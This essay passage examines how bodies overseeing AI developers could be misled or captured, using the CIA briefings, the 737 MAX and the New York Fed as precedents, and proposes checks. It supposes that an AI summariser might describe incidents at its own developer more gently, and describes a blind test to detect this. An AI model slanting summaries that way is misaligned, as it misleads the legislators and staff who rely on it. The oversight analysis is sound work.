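The best-documented case of bad briefings to an oversight body comes from intelligence. In December 2014, the US Senate Intelligence Committee published a summary of its study of the CIA's secret detention and interrogation programme. Its staff had reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records and examined 20 prominent cases in which the agency credited its harsh interrogation methods with a counterterrorism success. They found that all 20 accounts were wrong in fundamental respects. In some cases the methods had nothing to do with the success, and in others the CIA had obtained the information elsewhere.

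The CIA also controlled the timing and audience of its briefings. It did not tell the committee's leaders about the methods until September 2002, after interrogators had begun to use them. Bob Graham, then the chairman, asked for more information that year, but the agency did not provide it and noted internally that he would soon leave the committee. It kept the programme from all members except the chair and vice chair until 6 September 2006, the day President George W. Bush publicly acknowledged it. By then, 117 of the 119 known prisoners had entered CIA custody.

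The briefings the full committee received from that day on also contained many inaccuracies, according to the study. The CIA's director, Michael Hayden, nevertheless told foreign ambassadors that every member was "fully briefed". An agency can use a briefing as proof that legislators knew about a programme, and imply that they accepted it, even if they could not have judged the programme from what they heard.

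The CIA conceded some errors but denied systematically misleading anyone, and maintained that the programme had produced valuable intelligence. Republican members objected that the study included no interviews with CIA officers. The evidence that the committee received some false statements is still strong, because it comes largely from the agency's own cables and emails. But the study began after the programme had ended and took more than five years. An oversight body for a secret AI project would need to compare briefings with the logs while the project was still running.

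### When AI writes the brief

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) tested AI summaries of bills, and the poor results are hard to interpret. A summary must be accurate, coherent, relevant and objective, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026), so it could fail without containing a false statement.

CRS now wants to divide the work into steps and give AI the simpler ones. Its director, Karen Donfried, told a House hearing in June that a tool could first identify which bills were heading for a vote, so that analysts could concentrate on those. The Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service* includes her exchange with Representative Stephanie Bice. This sorting determines which bills the analysts write about, so if the tool overlooks one, members may have to vote on it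 before they have a summary.

Some congressional offices have started using AI without waiting for CRS. That same month, the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna submitted an amendment summary to the House Rules Committee that still contained the words "Claude responded:". According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1641*, she confirmed that her staff had used Anthropic's model for the summary but not for the amendment. FedScoop quotes her as saying that "most staff" use AI.

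Three of the five tools that CRS plans to compare in fiscal 2027 come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which Congress may soon regulate. A model from one of these companies might describe an incident at its own developer a little more gently, perhaps without anyone intending it. A slant in a popular model would reach every office that uses it, not just a few as with a lobbyist's visits, and staff would find the same wording wherever they checked.

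Such a slant could be hard to resist. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by researchers from UK AISI and Oxford, AI systems persuaded people better than debate champions did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is a reason not to judge a brief by how convincing it feels, but it does not show that AI briefs mislead legislators, because winning a donation is a different task from informing a senator.

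An oversight body can test whether an AI tool favours its own developer when it summarises incidents. It could write 50 reports of invented incidents, have the tool summarise each one twice with only the developer's name changed, and ask readers who cannot see the name to rate how serious each summary sounds. If the summaries regularly sound less serious when the report names the tool's own developer, staff should not use the tool for work on that company. The incidents have to be invented because a model might recognise a real one from its details.

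Staff can also give away information by using these tools. Legis1 notes that free chatbots are not closed systems and are unsuitable for confidential congressional material. A staffer who pastes draft questions for a hearing with OpenAI into ChatGPT and asks it to improve them may be giving the questions to the witness's company. The Library of Congress has asked for $5.4 million for its own AI platform, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). This platform would help with secrecy, but the slant could remain if it ran a developer's model.

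### Safeguards

An oversight body can hear from two briefers who want opposite decisions. If both have the same evidence and neither dares to lie about it, one will bring up the reassuring results and the other the alarming ones, so the overseer will probably hear about both. This fails if only the developer's briefer has seen the logs. It also fails if the two share an interest. A developer looking for investors and a campaigner who wants a ban may both gain by exaggerating what a model can do, so their agreement about its abilities is weak evidence. The body should choose the pair separately for each question, and give the briefer from outside the developer access to the evidence and time to prepare.

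Reading raw evidence is the best protection against a brief that is accurate but selective. If a brief summarises 1,200 transcripts, the director's technical aide can read twenty chosen at random and tell her whether the brief represents them fairly. A sample of twenty will usually miss rare behaviour, so the aide should also read the worst cases the evaluators found.

An overseer who examines the evidence herself may get a less informative briefing. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) extended the Crawford–Sobel model to a decision maker with some information of her own, and showed that the expert's messages can then become less informative. This is a theoretical possibility and hardly a reason to stay ignorant, but it is sensible to require the full written brief before the aide draws the sample, so that the briefer cannot leave the details for her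 to find.

Staff who disagree with a brief should be able to write their reasons in the same document, in their own words. American intelligence agencies do this in their joint estimates. In the classified estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons, the State Department's intelligence bureau recorded its doubts that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The public version, released the same month, left out much of the disagreement. Any shorter version of an AI brief should therefore keep the dissent, even if only in one sentence.

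Briefers should also state their uncertainty in numbers, because one reader may take "unlikely" to mean 5% and another 40%. The standard for American intelligence analysts ties such words to ranges, so that "unlikely" means 20% to 45%. Briefers on AI could do the same and add what evidence would change their minds. When a risk is too poorly understood for a useful number, they should write that nobody has measured it, as in the fourth brief on GPT-5.6 Sol.

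A briefer's probability estimates are of little use unless somebody later compares them with what happened. Suppose a briefer gives each of 20 possible events a 10% chance, and six of them happen. If his estimates were right and the events independent, six or more would happen only about 1% of the time, so his estimates are probably too low. Catastrophes are too rare for this kind of check, but a briefer can also forecast more ordinary events, such as whether a developer will repair a fault by its deadline, whether a second evaluator will confirm a result, or whether a model will misbehave during its first month of internal use.

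Once a year, someone outside the briefing team should score these forecasts and compare a random sample of briefs with the reports behind them. This would give overseers some idea of each briefer's bias, which the Crawford–Sobel model assumes they already know. Briefers would also know that a convenient "low" could count against them later. The scores should go to the overseers as well as the briefer's manager, who may have wanted the optimistic answer.

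## How to tell whether an oversight body has been captured

Scoring a briefer's forecasts can show that he plays down risks, but a captured oversight body may not keep the scores, or may ignore them. An outsider then has to judge the body by what it publishes and does. Even a disaster may not show whether a body was captured. Before the financial crisis of 2008, American bank regulators loosened many rules, usually in the way the banks wanted. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) found several of these decisions hard to defend, but hesitated to call the whole episode capture in Carpenter and Moss's strict sense. There were plausible arguments for looser rules at the time, and a policy can be reasonable when it is adopted and still have bad results.

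An outsider can therefore seldom prove capture. It is more realistic to look for the ways it usually happens and then test the innocent explanations.

### Money, jobs, information and outlook

The clearest records of possible capture involve money and jobs, since an outsider can often find out who pays an oversight body and where its staff went to work next. It is less clear how much the hope of a future job sways decisions, because studies of patent examiners and bank regulators have produced conflicting results.

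Capture through information leaves fewer traces than other kinds. A developer that holds all the data can withhold some of it, or supply more than the body can read. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, called the second problem information capture and illustrated it with the pollution rules of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). American law requires an agency to consider everything interested parties submit about a proposed rule and doesn't limit how much they submit. A company with enough lawyers and engineers can send comments, memos and petitions for years. Smaller groups can't afford to keep reading the file, so they drop out, and nobody is left to tell the agency which parts are wrong or irrelevant.

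Information capture, unlike the capture described in older theories, does not require a weak or corrupt official. According to Wagner, it can happen when nobody intends it and can defeat staff who are determined to resist it. The July investigators at OpenAI already had trouble with the volume of material, and left much of their reading to AI agents.

Wagner attributes the problem to the lack of any filter for what participants submit. An AI agency could require each developer to state its claims briefly and identify the log that supports each one, while the agency keeps its right to see everything else. Wagner also suggests that courts should defer more to an agency's rule when groups on different sides participated vigorously in making it.

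The fourth route is a shared outlook, which Kwak calls cultural capture. He argues that regulators are more likely to adopt a position if it comes from people they identify with, look up to, or know socially. In 2010, staff setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution. One of its executives introduced himself to someone he thought was on the bureau's team. "No, I'm one of you," replied the person, who worked for the bank's regulator.

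Much of the evidence for capture through status comes from laboratory experiments. In one, volunteers labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz got better offers from other players in a bargaining game, even though the experimenters had in effect assigned the label at random. The experiment shows that status can change behaviour, but not that it changed any banking rule. Kwak (2016) conceded this limit in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, because every regulatory decision has several possible causes.

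### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved the aircraft in 2017, and Boeing employees had done much of the checking on the agency's behalf.

The FAA has delegated work to company engineers for decades because it cannot employ enough of its own. It used to appoint these engineers individually, and they reported to the agency. From 2009, Boeing chose its own engineers for this work, and they reported to Boeing's managers. This gave the company influence over their jobs and over what the FAA learned.

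Boeing made MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, much more powerful during development, and some of the FAA officials who needed to know did not find out. In a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training a new aircraft requires. A jury acquitted the only one of them to face trial. Deceiving a regulator is different from capturing it, and Congress had itself encouraged the FAA to delegate certification work to manufacturers. Something closer to capture happened over the protection of the MAX's rudder cables, where House investigators found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected.

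Some warning signs were available before the crashes:

- In 2012 the Transportation Department's inspector general upheld complaints from FAA employees that their managers had not always backed them when they tried to hold Boeing to account.
- In 2015 the inspector general reported that the FAA had no effective way to work out how many staff it needed to oversee delegated work.
- In 2016 Boeing surveyed the employees who did this work. Of those who answered, 39% had felt undue pressure and 29% feared the consequences of reporting it. Congress obtained the survey only after the crashes.

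This evidence would have shown an outsider that the FAA was poorly placed to catch a mistake like MCAS, even though it would not have led them to MCAS itself. That was reason enough to have someone else repeat some of Boeing's safety assessments. Congress changed the rules in 2020, and the FAA must now approve the individuals a manufacturer selects. A regulator that relies on a developer's own staff should go further by running the survey on undue pressure itself every year and publishing the result.

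### The Federal Reserve Bank of New York

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the largest American banks and has long kept examiners in their offices. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis. Beim reported that staff deferred to the banks, feared contradicting their superiors, and sought consensus so persistently that their findings came out late and weak. He recommended hiring people who would speak up.

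Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in late 2011 as an examiner at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and says her superiors pressed her to change that conclusion. The Fed dismissed her after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts in 2014. In one extract, examiners discuss a meeting where they had gently questioned Goldman about a deal that a senior supervisor thought legal but shady. One examiner worries that pressing harder would discourage the bank from volunteering such information again. METR's investigators disclosed a similar worry about developers this August.

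The New York Fed denied her account and said it dismissed her because of her performance. A court threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds without ruling on the facts. The recordings cover only one examiner at one bank, and journalists chose the extracts. But they match what Beim had heard from other staff two years before she arrived.

Some of this closeness may be unavoidable. According to an article in The Conversation, the Federal Reserve relies on banks to pass its interest rates on to the economy, and on the largest ones to take over failing institutions in a crisis. Its examiners also need continuous contact with bankers to keep up with market changes. A government whose armed forces used a developer's models would have a similar reason to go easy on that developer.

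An outsider could have seen very little of this in 2010. Examiners' findings about a bank are confidential, and Beim's report stayed inside the New York Fed until the commission investigating the crisis released it in 2011. Outsiders could see, for example, that the head of JPMorgan Chase, a bank the New York Fed supervised, sat on the New York Fed's board of directors. That looked bad, though directors had no say in the supervision of individual banks. The best evidence was in the staff's disagreements, which is a reason to require an oversight body to publish them.

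### Evidence about AI policy

In early 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked AI policy experts how companies influence American policy. They held 17 interviews, one of them with a group. The experts most often named these channels:

| Channel | What it means | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies policymakers discuss | 15 |
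| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and social events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing research through money, computing power and jobs | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding data or releasing only favourable examples | 9 |
| Status | Deference to executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing coverage, for instance through sponsored content | 7 |

Only one expert mentioned flooding officials with information. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence the companies had. A former congressional staffer compared arguing with companies over technical details to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

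These figures count the interviews in which a channel came up, not how much it changed any policy. The interviewer showed the experts a table of possible channels, which probably prompted some answers. The sample wasn't random, and it included nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The United States had no regulator of such systems to capture at the time, so the study covers rulemaking and provides little evidence about enforcement.

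Newer work has more data but still measures attempts at influence better than results. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, looked for 27 patterns of corporate influence in 100 news articles about the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. They found 249 examples, including prominent claims that regulation stifles innovation or is mere red tape. But journalists tend to report conflict, so such articles are a poor sample of ordinary policymaking. Also, a company that argues against a rule has not necessarily captured anyone.

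*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested part of Wagner's theory on 2,664 public comments about 40 proposed US rules and requests for information on AI. Universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did in comments of the same length, which is not what we would expect if companies were overwhelming regulators with technical evidence. The paper found little support for the idea that comments alone produce information capture.

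That is useful evidence against one version of the worry, but the study left out the reports attached to comments, which might well contain a large amount of technical material, and it could not cover private meetings. An embedded evaluator also gets nearly all its information from the developer it examines, regardless of what public comments contain.

### Six checks

An outsider can start with the checks below. Any single bad result may have an innocent explanation, so it is only a reason to look further.

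| Check | Worrying sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of findings that went against the developer | Almost none over several years | The developer's systems are good |
| Decisions that a finding changed | Releases go ahead on the planned date, whatever the body reports | The developer repairs faults before the report is final |
| Agreement with back-checks | A second team finds many faults in work that the body approved | The body's testers are honest but weak |
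| Share of the budget and data that comes from the developer | Nearly all of either | Nobody else has the data |
| Where staff go next | Authors of mild reports join the company concerned | Few other employers need their skills |
| Published dissent | None, even in difficult cases | The staff really do agree |

The first check is the most tempting because it gives a single number, and it means very little alone. Suppose three oversight bodies each examine 100 safeguards and report faults in four. The share of adverse findings depends on three things:

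adverse findings = f × d × s

where f is the share of safeguards that are faulty, d the share of those faults that the staff detect, and s the share of detected faults that the body reports.

| Body | Faulty safeguards | Faults detected | Faults reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound body, careful developer | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Weak body, careless developer | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| Captured body, careless developer | 40 | 32 | 4 |

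All three bodies have an adverse rate of 4%. If a competent second team re-examined 20 of the 96 approved safeguards at each body, it would most likely find no fault at the sound body and seven or eight at each of the others. This back-check shows that something is wrong at two of the bodies, but not which of them is captured. Identifying the captured body requires comparing the staff's working papers with the published report. The captured body's papers would list 32 faults, 28 of which were left out of the report. Outsiders normally have no right to see such papers, so an inspector general or a legislature's auditors would have to make the comparison and publish the totals.

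A high rate of adverse findings, like a low one, proves little about whether an oversight body has been captured. A body can report dozens of trivial faults and leave out a serious one, so anyone counting the findings should separate them by severity and record any that managers downgraded.

The second check needs similar care, because a developer can politely acknowledge a finding without acting on it. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. To check an AI developer, an outsider could list each finding with its date and record what the developer did over the next three months. A repair or a delay would count, but a sentence in a system card thanking the evaluator would not.

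An oversight body's dependence on a company for funding should be measured separately from its dependence on that company for data. METR took no fee for its July investigation, yet OpenAI supplied practically all the evidence. A body in that position is exposed to capture through the information it receives, even though it appears financially independent. A useful measure of this exposure is how much of the data the body chose itself, for example by drawing its own sample from the logs.

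Few AI oversight bodies publish enough for anyone to run most of these checks. None of the embedded evaluators has had time to build a record yet, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Publishing the six figures in a yearly table would cost little and reveal no secrets, and a body that refused would at least have to explain why.

### Capture by someone other than the developer

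A captured oversight body usually serves the party it reviews, but it can also come to serve someone who wants that party to lose. A rival developer could capture a body by lending it engineers, funding shared tests, or holding seats on a committee that writes standards. The tests might then focus on the weaknesses of one kind of model. An industry-funded body is more exposed than most, even with a public majority on its board, because the public members' conflicts of interest can change over time. Nguyen and colleagues call this "composition drift".

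To detect a bias against one company, back-checkers have to repeat some adverse findings as well as some favourable ones. Suppose they confirm nine out of ten findings against one developer and only six out of ten against another. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 30% of the time, so it is only weak evidence that the second company was treated unfairly. With so few frontier developers, it may take years to collect enough cases.

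Companies in other industries may want a strict AI regulator to protect their own income. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists groups whose income AI could threaten, including lawyers, media companies and the health care industry. Each could press a central AI regulator to restrict systems that compete with its members, and describe the restrictions as safety measures.

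A political faction can capture a body from above. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) criticises proposals for AI oversight for rarely considering the regulator itself as the threat, and cites the conversion of the American safety institute into CAISI as an example of how quickly a government's goals can change. Voters are entitled to change policy, so a new direction after an election is not capture in itself. It would be more worrying if a body started clearing models it had criticised, or singling out one company, without new evidence. Comparing its tests and reports from before and after the change of government would show this, if both sets are public.

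A security agency has a subtler conflict of interest, because it may want to keep a dangerous capability or an unrepaired fault for its own use. The US National Security Agency reportedly exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before warning the company. Hackers stole the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, and the tool was used in the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disrupted British hospitals and many other organizations. An oversight body should therefore record how long it takes to tell a developer about each serious fault, and who asked for any delay. Nguyen and colleagues add that the public won't trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.

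Capture by one school of thought about AI risk is the hardest kind to judge. People who expected AI to become catastrophically dangerous were among the first to test for that danger, so a body that wants experienced testers will hire many of them. Another body might recruit mainly engineers who think such fears are far-fetched. Either body could be captured through the mechanisms Kwak describes without any company's help, because staff would trust colleagues who share their assumptions. Kwak notes that some critics say environmental groups have captured the EPA in this way, though other scholars have rebutted the claim.

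A shared belief may be correct, so a better sign of capture is that no evidence could change it. METR has good reason to think that a sharp fall in misbehaviour could be bad news, but if a body treats both more and less misbehaviour as alarming, no result could prove it wrong. The body should state before a test which results would reassure it, and say afterwards whether it got them.

An outsider can also look at what a body reads. Tran and colleagues cite research which found that only 5% of the scientific papers cited by American congressional committees and think tanks were cited on both sides of the party divide. If an AI oversight body's reports cite only one camp, the body should ask a competent member of the other camp to review a draft, and publish the review.

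### Whether costly review favours incumbents

An oversight body can help the largest developers even by being strict with them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler's claim that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". In the best-known version of his theory, established firms welcome strict rules because newcomers cannot afford to comply. The argument deserves attention in AI, where the heads of the leading companies have asked for regulation.

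Audits cost a small company a larger share of its revenue. If the yearly audit under the FRONTIER Act cost $5 million, or $15 million over three years, a developer with $50 million in revenue over that period, the lowest figure at which the duty applies, would spend 30% of its revenue on audits, while one with $5 billion would spend 0.3%. Waiting for a scarce assessor also hurts the smaller company more, because it has less money to cover its expenses while its model is off the market.

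But the same bill applies the duty only to developers that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI in those three years, so $15 million is at most 1.5% of that spending. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that barriers to entry are not a real concern when a training run costs a billion dollars. The use of AI rules against competitors came up in only three of the interviews, and most of the experts feared weak rules or none. The interviews took place before any of the current proposals, when assessors were not yet a bottleneck.

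Some requirements would still protect incumbents for no good reason. For example, requiring every developer to have a fifty-person safety department would keep small companies out without showing whether anyone's models are dangerous. A rule that a model must withstand a given set of attacks addresses the danger directly, and a small team can meet it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* suggests keeping fixed costs down with free compliance software, grants for academic and nonprofit developers, and requirements that rise with a model's capability. Under the last of these, a small company with a very dangerous model would still face the full review.

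An outsider can check whether review is protecting incumbents if the oversight body publishes its fees, waiting times and rejection rates separately for large and small developers. The yearly federal review of the assessor market could use the same figures. If small companies wait three times as long for the same test, the government should pay for more assessors or reserve some of the assessors' time for newcomers.
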